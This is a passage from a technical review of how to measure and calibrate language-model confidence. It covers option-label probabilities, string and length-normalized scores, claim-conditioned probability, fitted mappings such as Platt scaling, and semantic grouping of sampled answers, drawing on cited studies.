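With an error of only 0.001, a text of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the limit is about 15.3. Entropy with that vocabulary can't exceed ln 50,000, or about 10.8, so the limit rules out nothing. It is provably the best possible worst-case limit.

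### Does a larger model drift less?

Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion) and Pythia (410 million to 12 billion). Each model received 128 tokens of a human-written Wikipedia passage, a story from Reddit or a solution to a programming problem, and then continued it for up to 1,024 tokens, with 5,000 examples in each setting. Log loss on the human text stayed flat or fell slightly across positions, but the entropy of the generated text kept rising.

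They then fitted the gap between entropy and log loss as a power of model size. An exponent of 0 means larger models drift as much as smaller ones, and a negative exponent means they drift less.

| Text | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | about 0 | about −0.13 | 0.089 |
| Stories | about 0 | about −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Code | about −0.2 | about −0.35 | −0.33 |

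Across all four families, the exponent was around −0.05 for the two kinds of ordinary text. At that rate, a model ten times larger has a gap only 11% smaller, and halving the gap would take a model about a million times larger. For code, the exponent was around −0.3, so a model ten times larger has half the gap.

The predictions in the last column come from a simplified model in which generation goes wrong permanently as soon as it produces a token that appeared only once in training. In ordinary text, more data keeps adding new rare words, so the chance of drawing one hardly falls. In code, rare words are a smaller share, and the chance falls faster. The fit is encouraging, but it rests on three datasets, and Cao and colleagues say more are needed. They suspect changes in training data explain why the newer families do better, but most developers don't publish enough detail to check.

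### What truncated sampling does

Chatbots write long, coherent texts despite this, partly because developers suppress unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sampling drops tokens whose probability is too small relative to the top token's. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens even less likely without removing any.

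Cao and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8. Lower temperatures reduced entropy but raised log loss on human text, because the model gave too little probability to the less common things people write. The temperature at which entropy matched log loss was similar for small and large models. Matching the two averages this way therefore doesn't restore calibration token by token. Instruction tuning also lowered entropy and raised log loss in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and in the largest models entropy ended up below log loss. Llama 3 showed the opposite changes, which Cao and colleagues suspect came from a problem with its tokenizer settings.

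Truncation also changes the confidence. If the top token has probability 0.6 and top-p sampling keeps tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.9, the software draws the top token with probability 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.67. If 0.6 was calibrated on human text, 0.67 is overconfident on that text. A tester should record probabilities before truncation and at temperature 1, or state which settings produced them.

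Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure could in principle match entropy to log loss without raising the loss. It lowers or raises each candidate token's probability according to how uncertain the text after it would be. They call it impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, built a version that needs less computation because it looks a limited number of steps ahead and computes the uncertainty for only a few candidates. They report better results than top-k, top-p and min-p on creative writing, summaries and school mathematics. For the writing tasks, much of the evidence comes from another language model judging which text is better, which is stronger evidence that the text improved than that the probabilities are calibrated.

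## Reading confidence from answer-option probabilities

If an answer is one token long, its next-token probability can serve as the model's confidence in the whole answer. Multiple-choice questions make this possible by labeling each possible answer with a letter and asking for only the letter. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" all become "B", so there is no need to group wordings by meaning, and the letter can be checked against the answer key.

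Obtaining the confidence takes three steps:

1. Write out the question and its labelled options, and end the prompt where the label should come next.
2. Read the probability that the model gives to each label as the next token.
3. Normalize these probabilities by dividing each one by their sum. The largest result is the confidence in the model's choice.

Suppose the model gives 0.42 to A, 0.18 to B, 0.09 to C, 0.06 to D and the other 0.25 to tokens that aren't labels. The labels add up to 0.75, so the normalized confidence in A is 0.42 / 0.75 = 0.56. This forecast is conditional on the model producing a label. The condition always holds if software forces the model to pick a letter, but if the model can write freely, a quarter of its replies begin some other way. Some of these may go on to "The answer is A" and others may be refusals. The 0.56 applies to them only if they would have split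 among the options in the same proportions as the rest.

The tester also has to find the probability of every label. Many models have separate tokens for "A" with and without a leading space, and the probabilities of both count towards A. A label can also be missing from the short list of likely tokens that the software returns. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, left the base version of Google's Gemma 3 out of a comparison because no label appeared among its 20 most likely tokens.

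They tried four prompts, each with three worked examples, and measured the total probability on the four labels, averaged over questions and models.

| Prompt | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, then "Correct Answer:" | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| No instructions, then "The correct answer is" | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Instructions, then "The label of the correct answer choice is" | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
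| Instructions, then a special answer tag | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.002 |

The total probability on the labels depends heavily on the prompt, so a low total mostly means that the model has not picked up the format, rather than that it is unsure of the answer. Normalizing removes this effect and made one of Mistral's base models much better calibrated. Müller and colleagues used the first prompt for their main results because it had the highest average. But with base models, this prompt left less than a quarter of the probability on the labels, and the plain prompt would have suited them better.

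### Scoring the letter or the text

The alternative is to leave out the letters and compute the string probability of each option's text as a continuation of the question. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) explained that this method is flawed because strings with the same meaning compete for a limited amount of probability. The option "computer" loses some to "PC" even if "PC" is not on the list.

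*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) illustrates this with a question whose correct option is "whirlpool bath" and whose wrong options include "puddle". Here are invented probabilities for a version with only those two options.

| String | On the list? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| hot tub | no | 0.38 |
| jacuzzi | no | 0.20 |
| puddle | yes | 0.08 |
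| whirlpool bath | yes | 0.06 |
| anything else | no | 0.28 |

Normalizing over the two listed strings gives "puddle" 0.57 and "whirlpool bath" 0.43, so the model appears to choose the puddle. But the three names for the bath have a combined probability of 0.64, which is 89% of the probability on the two meanings. The 2023 paper measures the amount of competition as

Σ over options [P(any wording of the option) − P(the option's own text)]

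which here is (0.64 − 0.06) + (0.08 − 0.08) = 0.58.

According to the same paper, competition can't change the chosen option if the total probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. This holds when one option has probability 0.55, the other has 0.30 and unlisted strings have 0.15, but competition can still distort the confidence. Normalizing over the two options gives the first 0.65, while the probability of its meaning would be 0.70 if all the unlisted strings were other wordings of it, and 0.55 if they were all wordings of the second.

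Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing each option's probability by how likely that text is in the task before the model sees the question. If "puddle" has a general probability of 0.004 and "whirlpool bath" 0.001, the scores become 0.08 / 0.004 = 20 and 0.06 / 0.001 = 60, so the correct option scores higher. This helps with choosing an answer, but a score of 60 is not a probability, and there is no reason to expect the scores to be calibrated after rescaling them to add up to 1.

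Adding up the probabilities of several wordings of an answer gives a more suitable forecast than using the probability of one wording. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that the language model T5 was poorly calibrated over candidate answers, and that phrasing each answer in several ways improved its calibration.

When a model answers with an option's letter, different wordings of the same answer don't compete for probability. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic, compared lettered options with a format that lists the options without letters, so that the model has to write out the full answer. Calibration was worse without the letters. Kadavath and colleagues also consider it crucial that the model sees the options before it answers, because otherwise it might split its probability between "Washington"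 and "George Washington, the first US president".

### Effects of the prompt

A model may also favour a certain letter or position whatever the option contains. One check is to average the normalized probability of A over a test. For a calibrated model, this average equals the fraction of questions on which A is right. If A is right on 25% of the questions and its average probability is 0.35, the model favours A.

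To reduce the bias, the tester can ask each question several times, rotating the options so that each one appears once under every letter, and average each option's probabilities. If "Canberra" gets 0.80 as option A and 0.50 as option B in a two-option question, its averaged confidence is 0.65. This average comes from two calls to the model, so it may not be calibrated for an application that asks only once.

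Worked examples in the prompt can also improve calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found better calibration with five examples than with none. They drew the examples at random from the same test, and for one benchmark from the same subtask, so the model saw the subject and style of the questions as well as the format. Someone who has no similar questions with known answers may not get the same improvement.

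Changing a single option can hurt calibration much more. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above" in MMLU, a large set of exam questions on 57 subjects. They did this to make the model judge whether any of the options is right, rather than only weigh them against each other. Accuracy fell sharply, and the probabilities for that option became much worse calibrated. Even their largest model chose it too rarely, and giving it 20 worked examples did not help.

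### Early results for base and tuned models

Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA, a reading test, a logic test and all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. With lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, even on the logic questions, which were hard for them. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case. But across the BIG Bench tasks, a model's accuracy on a task had no visible relationship to its calibration on that task.

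The TruthfulQA result may seem surprising because the test targets false beliefs that a model can learn from its training text. Seeing the true answer next to the tempting one in this format probably helps the model. The same model might not be calibrated if it had to write its own answer to the same question.

Their ECE used ten bins with equal numbers of cases and counted only the most likely option on each question. They note that counting every option would have given a smaller ECE. With four options, most of the probabilities belong to wrong answers, many of which are easy to rule out. Two ECEs for the same model can differ because one counts every option and the other counts only the most likely one.

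Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. These models looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing their scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. The researchers warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that a temperature couldn't correct.

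OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared a much stronger model before and after instruction tuning. According to Müller and colleagues, the report showed that ECE got worse but did not analyse how the distribution of scores had changed.

Other early evidence was more encouraging. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. In a group of answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right. Among answers to which its predecessor, GPT-3.5, gave a similar probability, only 55% were right. The paper suggested that calibration might improve with scale, but two models and one exam are not enough to establish a trend.

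Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, looked for the trend in many more models. The March 2025 version covers 15 chat models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, on five multiple-choice datasets. Most models assigned probabilities above 0.95 even to groups of answers of which only 60% were right. More accurate models were not better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.07). Llama 3.1 had a much lower calibration error than Llama 3.0 at almost the same accuracy, so the difference must have come from something other than general ability, perhaps a change in training.

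### Polarization

The broadest recent evidence comes from the first experiment of Müller and colleagues, who compared about 20 open-weight models, most of them in families with a base version and one or more tuned versions. The models answered 25,316 questions from four datasets: MMLU (mostly recall), ARC-Challenge (school science), GSM8K-MC (school mathematics problems converted to multiple choice) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The researchers forced each model to answer with one of the four letters and took the probability of that letter as the model's confidence. Reasoning models wrote their reasoning trace first, so their confidence was the probability of the letter at the end.

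Instruction tuning made ECE worse in most model families. Many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter regardless of the question, a pattern the paper calls polarization. Mistral's instruction-tuned models were an exception.

Polarization is different from overconfidence. A model that gives 0.9 to answers that are right 80% of the time and 0.7 to answers that are right 60% of the time is overconfident, but the answers it scores lower are still more likely to be wrong. A fully polarized model gives about 0.99 to every answer, so its ECE depends only on its accuracy. Its ECE is 0.04 on an easy test where it is right 95% of the time and 0.49 on a hard test where it is right half the time.

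The experiment also found substantially higher ECE on GSM8K-MC and GPQA than on MMLU. Müller and colleagues take this as a sign that token probabilities become unreliable on questions that need several steps of reasoning. But polarized models would show the same result on any harder test, whether or not it required reasoning.

The reasoning models split into two groups:

- **Polarized:** OpenAI's two gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral, whose traces tended to settle on one option early.
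- **Less polarized:** Qwen3 and two models from DeepSeek's R1 line, whose traces compared several options. Their probabilities remained spread out, and they were about as well calibrated as base models or better.

Müller and colleagues conclude that the split follows the provider, not the size or architecture of the model, and suspect that differences in training explain it. They stress that this is only a hypothesis, because the companies don't disclose enough about their training to test it. The sample is also small, with six reasoning models from four providers. Mistral has models on both sides of the split, since its instruction-tuned models mostly didn't show polarization but Magistral did.

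The result for Magistral is weaker than the others because the model almost never finished its reasoning. The experimenters cut its reasoning off at 4,096 tokens, added a sentence telling it to answer with a single label, and read the probabilities. A model cut off this way might well put nearly all its probability on one label, even if it would have been less certain after finishing.

### Whether polarized scores still rank answers

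According to Müller and colleagues, a polarized model has lost all discrimination, and no later correction can restore it. Plaut and colleagues found that badly calibrated probabilities can still separate right answers from wrong ones. The October 2024 version of their paper reports the AUROC for each of 14 models, averaged over five datasets and two prompt wordings.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
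|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | 0.69 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67% | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | 0.76 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 0.86 |

Plaut and colleagues found that more accurate models were generally better at giving their correct answers higher confidence than their wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. SOLAR and Mixtral were exceptions, with lower AUROC than Llama 2 70B despite being more accurate. Accuracy had no significant correlation with calibration error. AUROC also varied by dataset, averaging 0.72 on ARC-Challenge but 0.58 on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.

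The two papers disagree about whether any information is left in scores that all look like 1. With two options, the probability of the favoured one depends only on the gap g between their logits:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

A logit gap of 7 between two options gives the higher one a probability of 0.9991, and a gap of 12 gives 0.999994. Both fall in the top bin of a reliability diagram and round to 1.00 at two decimals. But AUROC depends only on the order of the unrounded probabilities, so it can still be high if wrong answers tend to have smaller gaps. A temperature of 5 would turn the two probabilities into 0.80 and 0.92, which can then be checked against accuracy.

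If the size of the gap has nothing to do with correctness, no temperature will help. Müller and colleagues argue that this happens when the gaps are so large, because the differences between them are mostly noise. They did not test this with other temperatures, and they reported AUROC but did not use it to judge the scores. The results for Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo show that option probabilities can be overconfident and still informative, so the claim is too strong for chat models in general. It may be true of some newer models. GPT-4.1's placement decisions, described earlier, needed a temperature of 16.5, and their AUROC was only about 0.62 afterwards.

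A tester can determine whether a given model's answer-option probabilities predict correctness by using a few hundred questions with known answers. It is best to save the log-probabilities unrounded, compute AUROC, and fit a temperature only if AUROC is clearly above 0.5.

Plaut and colleagues also showed what ranking is worth without calibration. They let each model abstain from a question, and scored it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, answering is worth p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive when

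p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 2 the threshold is 2/3, which a calibrated model could use without adjustment, but a model whose probabilities never drop below 0.95 would never abstain. Plaut and colleagues instead picked the threshold that worked best on 20 questions with known answers. With c = 2, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions and Llama 3 70B's from 35.2 to 46.5. GPT-4 Turbo gained less, from 60.0 to 65.2, because it had fewer mistakes to avoid. With c = 1, Llama 3 70B gained nothing.

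None of this evidence covers the strongest current models. Plaut and colleagues could not include OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini because the API returned no probabilities for them, and the newest models in Müller and colleagues' comparison date from August 2025.

### From options to open questions

A calibrated confidence on answer options predicts whether the model will pick the right item from a particular list, so it depends on what else is in the list. In the Canberra question, the model's answers named Canberra with probability 0.65 and Sydney with probability 0.35. If the options are Canberra, Sydney, Perth and Hobart, and the model keeps the same proportions, its confidence in Canberra is 0.65. If Darwin replaces Sydney, its confidence is close to 1. The model could be calibrated on both kinds of list, because it would be right more often on the easier one, but only 0.65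 matches its confidence on the open question.

Real lists vary in this way. The wrong options may omit the model's most likely mistake, or include a plausible one that it would never have written. A list also contains the right answer by design, and the results with "none of the above" suggest that models make poor use of an option that removes this guarantee. On an open question, the model might never produce the right answer, and its confidence has to allow for that.

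One way to use option probabilities on open questions is to let the model write an answer and then ask it whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) then comes from a two-option question, so label bias and polarization can affect it as well.

The effect of tuning seems to carry over in part to semantic calibration. On open questions with answers grouped by meaning, Nakkiran and colleagues found that a base model was better calibrated than a version tuned with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses with one marked as better. But a model with poorly calibrated option probabilities can still have good semantic calibration. In a second experiment on instruction-tuned and reasoning models, Müller and colleagues found that agreement among repeated answers was well calibrated, even for models whose option probabilities had polarized.

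## Using the probability of an exact output string

Most answers are longer than one letter, and the simplest confidence measure for them is string probability, the product of the probabilities of all the answer's tokens. Computing it takes one generation and its log-probabilities. It estimates how likely the right output is to match this string character for character.

### When the exact string is the right event

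The probability of an exact string is the right one to use when only one form of the answer is acceptable, as with a part number, a postcode, a date in a required format, or a classification label that software compares with a single gold label (the one the test set counts as right). Any other string is wrong in these cases, so a calibrated string probability is also a calibrated probability that the answer is correct.

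The probability of an exact output string is the wrong measure of confidence in a sentence, a summary or a piece of code, because each can usually take many correct forms. Even in SQL, the standard language for databases, two queries written differently can return the same rows.

Even for codes, the product of token probabilities has to include the end token. Without it, the product for "12" is the probability that the output begins with "12", which also covers "120" and "125". If a program strips a final full stop before comparing codes, "4471-B" and "4471-B." are the same answer, so the tester should add their probabilities.

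Software that forces a model's output into a valid format can also distort the measured confidence. Suppose the only valid codes are A7 and B7, and the model starts with "A" or "B" with probability 0.5 each. It then writes "7" with probability 0.1 after "A" and 0.9 after "B". Without the software, it produces A7 with probability 0.05 and B7 with probability 0.45, so A7 makes up 10% of its valid outputs. If the software blocks invalid tokens at each step, "7" becomes certain after either letter, and A7 gets probability 0.5. The tester can avoid this distortion by computing each valid code's probability without the software, then dividing each by their sum.

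### The effect of length

If every token has probability 0.7, a 4-token answer has probability 0.7⁴ = 0.24, and a 40-token answer has probability 0.7⁴⁰, or about 6 in 10 million. The second number may be perfectly calibrated as the probability of an exact match, because a reference text will almost never match a 40-token sentence word for word, but it is useless for predicting whether the sentence is true.

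Length also distorts comparisons between answers. A short wrong answer will usually have a higher string probability than a long correct one, so a ranking by string probability partly reflects length.

A long string can still have a high probability. A model copying a 40-token identifier from its prompt might give each token probability 0.999, and the whole string would then have probability 0.96. Length can also make errors more likely. If a part number has ten tokens and the model is 95% sure of each, the chance of getting all ten right is only 0.60, and this is the probability the user needs.

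### Length normalization

The usual correction takes the L-th root of the string probability, where L is the number of tokens:

score = P(string | question)^(1/L) = exp[(ln p₁ + … + ln p_L) / L]

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Both answers in the example above, with 4 and 40 tokens, now score 0.7.

The length-normalized score of 0.7 is not the probability of any event. It equals each token's probability here only because those probabilities are all the same. A two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.98 and 0.5 also scores 0.7, but neither token has that probability, and the whole string has a probability of 0.49. The score also can't be the chance that the whole string is right, because four different 4-token answers could each have probability 0.24 and score 0.7, but at most one of them can match the reference. *MARS* (2024) also notes that length-normalized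 scores do not correspond to an actual probability distribution.

The Canberra example shows what normalization does to a ranking. Leaving out the end token, which was certain there, the scores are:

| Complete answer | Words | String probability | Length-normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| It's Canberra | 2 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| The capital is Canberra | 4 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
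| Sydney | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| It's Sydney | 2 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The five scores add up to 1.93. The longest answer went from fourth place to first because the model was uncertain only about the word "The", and its certainty about the next three words raised the average.

High-probability tokens can hide an improbable one in the same way. If a 40-token answer has 39 tokens at 0.99 and a name at 0.1, its normalized score is 0.93. The score may still be useful for ranking answers, but finding out how often answers scoring 0.93 are correct requires checking them against real results.

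### Early tests

In 2020, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* used string probabilities to score candidate answers to questions. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers showed the model the options and normalized the string probabilities of their texts. For questions about a passage, the candidates were up to five likely spans from the passage. The researchers left out questions with free-form answers because a correct answer can be paraphrased, and they found paraphrases hard to score.

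The main model was UnifiedQA, a 3-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 trained further on question answering. It was right 77% of the time on ordinary multiple-choice tests, with an ECE of 0.095, and 44% of the time on a harder exam-style test, with an ECE of 0.222. These ECEs count every candidate answer, so they probably understate the model's miscalibration. Most confidences were close to 0 or 1.

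Wording mattered even with a list of candidate answers. In one example, the correct option, "devoted", got a probability of 0.04, while its paraphrase "dedicated" got 0.94. "Commitment" got 0.11 and "dedication" 0.39, so the four figures add up to 1.48 and can't all come from one distribution over answers. The researchers summed the probabilities of each candidate's paraphrases and normalized again.

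Sentences vary more in length than exam options do. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) studied translation and speech recognition, using groups of six to ten models that differed only in their random starting points. They combined the models' probabilities and tested whether the length-normalized string score could find bad outputs. To do this, they sorted the outputs from least to most confident, replaced them with the reference texts in that order, and measured how quickly average quality improved. A result of 0 means the order was no better than random, and 100 means it tracked quality perfectly.

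| Test | Raw string score | Length-normalized score | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, clean audiobooks | 56.3 | 68.5 | 64.7 |
| Speech, harder audiobooks | 54.4 | 76.0 | 73.5 |
| Speech, meetings | 26.6 | 66.8 | 57.9 |
| English–German news | 30.7 | 46.6 | 29.9 |

Normalization helped on every test. The string score also beat the average entropy of the token distributions. Malinin and Gales attribute this to entropy including tokens the model did not write. Translation results were lower, partly because their quality measure counts overlapping words, so a good translation in different words looks like an error.

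When the English–German system was given French sentences, it tended to copy them into the output with high confidence. Because it was more confident on the French, the normalized score separated English from French input with an AUROC of only 0.22, far worse than chance. The high string probability correctly reflected what the system was likely to write, but not whether that output was a translation.

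All of this is evidence about ranking, and for groups of models rather than one. Malinin and Gales left calibration to future research.

### Weighting and filtering tokens

Length normalization gives every token the same weight, 1/L. A natural improvement is to give more weight to the tokens that carry the answer:

score = p₁^w₁ · p₂^w₂ · … · p_L^w_L, where the weights add up to 1

In the 40-token answer above, putting a weight of 0.5 on the name and spreading the rest evenly would lower the score from 0.93 to 0.31. MARS (Meaning-Aware Response Scoring) is a method of this kind. A weighted score still isn't a probability, and it also depends on the method that assigns the weights.

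Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, went further and changed the token probabilities themselves. They argue that a model writing a biography can be uncertain about what kind of fact to give next, how to word it, or what the fact is. Only uncertainty about the fact suggests an error. Their method, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), tries to remove the rest:

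1. Split the text into atomic claims, each stating one fact, and match the words of each claim to the original text. The researchers used GPT-4 for the splitting.
2. For each word in a claim, take the model's ten most likely words at that position, with their probabilities.
3. Put each alternative in place of the original word, and use a small entailment model to compare the two versions of the claim up to that point. It labels the new version as entailing the original, contradicting it, or neutral.
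4. Divide the probability of the entailing words (including the original) by the probability of the entailing and contradicting words together. Neutral words drop out. Function words such as "the" get a score of 1.
5. Multiply the scores of all the words in the claim. One minus the product is the claim's uncertainty, and software can highlight claims above a threshold chosen on validation data.

Suppose the model writes "The museum opens at noon", with these invented probabilities after "at":

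| Next word | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|
| noon | 0.30 | original |
| midday | 0.10 | entails |
| ten | 0.20 | contradicts |
| the | 0.25 | neutral (it could begin "the end of May") |

The score for "noon" is (0.30 + 0.10) / (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.20) = 0.67, compared with a raw probability of 0.30.

CCP can mislead because it is conditional on the words already written. In the Canberra example, the answer "Canberra" scores 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.25) = 0.56, assuming the entailment model labels "It's" and "The" neutral. "It's Canberra" scores 0.64. "The capital is Canberra" scores 1.00, because the model never names Sydney after "The capital is". All three answers mean the same thing, and the model's total probability for that meaning is 0.65.

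Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of 100 famous people, written by seven models in four languages. In English, an automatic fact-checker with access to Wikipedia decided which claims were supported. CCP had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71 on the four English models, 0.04 to 0.07 higher than the raw string probability of the claim. Length normalization did slightly worse than the raw probability on all four, perhaps because short claims differ less in length than whole sentences do. On 100 claims checked by hand, CCP reached 0.78 and the automatic fact-checker 0.72, though this is a small sample.

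The AUROC of 0.66 for two of the four models is modest. For GPT-4 writing in Arabic, CCP reached 0.56, and no other method did better. CCP also needs the probabilities of several alternatives at each position. OpenAI's API returned only five at the time, and using five instead of ten lowered AUROC by 0.02 on the other models.

Fadeeva and colleagues did not examine calibration, though they note that CCP scores could be calibrated afterwards like any others. They designed the method for single claims, and Müller and colleagues found that it fails when applied to whole long answers, as discussed in a later section.

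### Fitting a mapping on held-out questions

To turn any of these scores into a forecast that the answer is correct, the tester needs questions with known answers that played no part in choosing the score. There are two standard mappings, which *Text-to-SQL Calibration* (2024) defines for SQL queries. Platt scaling passes the raw score r through an S-shaped curve with two fitted numbers, t and b:

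confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(t·r + b))

Isotonic regression fits a step function that can rise but never fall. It is more flexible and needs more data.

Suppose Platt scaling on length-normalized scores gives t = 6 and b = −4. Scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 then become confidences of 0.27, 0.55 and 0.80. These confidences are forecasts of an event, so a tester can check them on new questions.

*Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies* (2025) found that raw output probabilities were badly miscalibrated for every model and dataset it tested. Platt scaling cut expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.37 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Spider, a standard SQL benchmark. The paper then added inputs to the Platt scaling curve based on how often parts of the query recurred in the model's other outputs, which in some cases more than halved the remaining error.

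*Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) reports Brier scores, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For the DIAL-SQL system, rescaling the raw scores to run from 0 to 1 gave a score of 0.239. Platt scaling lowered this to 0.16 and isotonic regression to 0.152.

Improvements like these don't show that the scores are informative. If 80% of the answers on a test are right, a constant confidence of 0.8 is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16. A mapping fitted to uninformative scores will end up close to this constant, so testers should compare the mapped confidence with it. Platt scaling with a positive t never changes the order of the answers, and isotonic regression can only create ties, so neither can fix a score that doesn't rank right answers above wrong ones.

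A temperature applied to the tokens, by contrast, changes each token's probability before the multiplication, so it can reorder whole answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* fitted one temperature for each model on separate calibration questions. This improved calibration and ranking on short-answer questions for three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, although several of the paper's scores add up string scores within a semantic class, a method covered in the next section.

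A fitted mapping can also fail when the questions change. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* fitted a temperature of 1.35 on one group of multiple-choice datasets, but the best value for the test datasets was 1.13. The fitted temperature overcorrected and left the model underconfident on its most confident answers.

Mixing short and long answers causes a similar problem within a single test. Suppose that short answers with string probability 0.2 are right 30% of the time, because the model's probability is spread over different facts, and long answers with the same string probability are right 90% of the time, because it is spread only over different wordings. If the two kinds are equally common, a mapping based on string probability alone gives both a confidence of 0.6, which is calibrated on average but 0.3 too high for the short answers and 0.3 too low for the long ones. Fitting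 the mapping to both the log-probability and the number of tokens estimates the effect of length from the data, and the tester can then check short and long answers separately.

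## Grouping sampled answers by meaning

The probability of an exact string covers only one way of wording an answer. To estimate the probability of the answer itself, a tester can ask the model the same question many times and count how often each meaning comes up:

1. Fix the collapsing function B, the rule that assigns answers to semantic classes, before looking at any results.
2. Sample M answers to the question independently, and record the temperature.
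3. Use B to assign every answer to a class.
4. Find the class with the most answers, breaking ties at random. This is the plurality answer, and its share of the M answers is the semantic confidence.
5. Assign the reference answer to a class with the same B, and score the plurality answer as right if the two classes match.

Doing this for a whole set of questions gives the confidences and outcomes needed for a reliability diagram and an ECE.

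The share estimates the probability of a class, defined earlier as a sum over strings:

P(class k | question) = Σ P(z | question), over every string z with B(z) = k

Nobody can compute the sum directly, because an answer can have an unlimited number of wordings. But each sample falls in class k with probability equal to the sum, so the share of samples in class k equals that probability on average. If the probability is 0.65, the standard error of the share is about 0.15 with 10 samples and 0.07 with 50.

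A tester with access to log-probabilities could instead add up the probabilities of the distinct strings sampled in each class. For the Canberra question, this gives exactly 0.65 once all three wordings have appeared. The method fails for sentence-length answers, because ten samples will probably be ten different strings, each with a tiny probability, and nearly all of the class's probability belongs to wordings that were not sampled.

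### Three ways to build classes

String normalization is the collapsing function that needs the least compute. It removes capitals, punctuation and words like "the", and treats answers that are then identical as the same. It is reproducible and applies the same rule to every question. But it puts "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" in different classes, so it suits prompts that ask for only a name or number.

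*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) puts two answers in the same class if each implies the other, a test called two-way entailment. A small entailment model, of the kind also used in claim-conditioned probability, checks both directions, because "1 October 1998" implies "1998" but not the reverse. Kuhn and colleagues first attach the question to each answer, since "Paris" alone is not a statement and can't imply anything. They labelled 300 answers by hand and found that the entailment model's judgements were 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% accurate on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage.

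Comparing every pair of answers takes 45 comparisons for ten answers and 1,225 for fifty. Kuhn and colleagues make fewer by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing class. This is valid only if A matches C whenever A matches B and B matches C. Sameness of meaning follows this rule, but an entailment model's outputs may not. Suppose the model matches "50,000" with "52,000" and "52,000" with "54,000", but not "50,000" with "54,000". If "52,000" comes first, all three answers end up in one class. If "50,000" comes first, "54,000" gets its own class, so the confidence depends on the order of the samples.

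A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested both such models and specialised entailment models in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Nakkiran and colleagues have a strong model extract a short standard answer from each sample, then group the samples by these answers. This takes one call per sample, and the order of the samples doesn't matter. The judge should not be given the reference answer at this stage, because it might then favour answers that resemble it.

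These methods can be combined. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, by Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, rewrites numbers as digits and dates in a single format before checking for two-way entailment. It does this because entailment models often fail to match "20" with "twenty", and often treat nearby dates, such as 19 and 20 December 1988, as the same.

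### What grouping errors do to confidence

Suppose the model gives the probabilities in the earlier Canberra table, and the grouping goes wrong in different ways.

| Grouping | Class probabilities | Plurality answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.65, 0.35 | Canberra | 0.65 |
| "The capital is Canberra" split off | 0.50, 0.35, 0.15 | Canberra | 0.50 |
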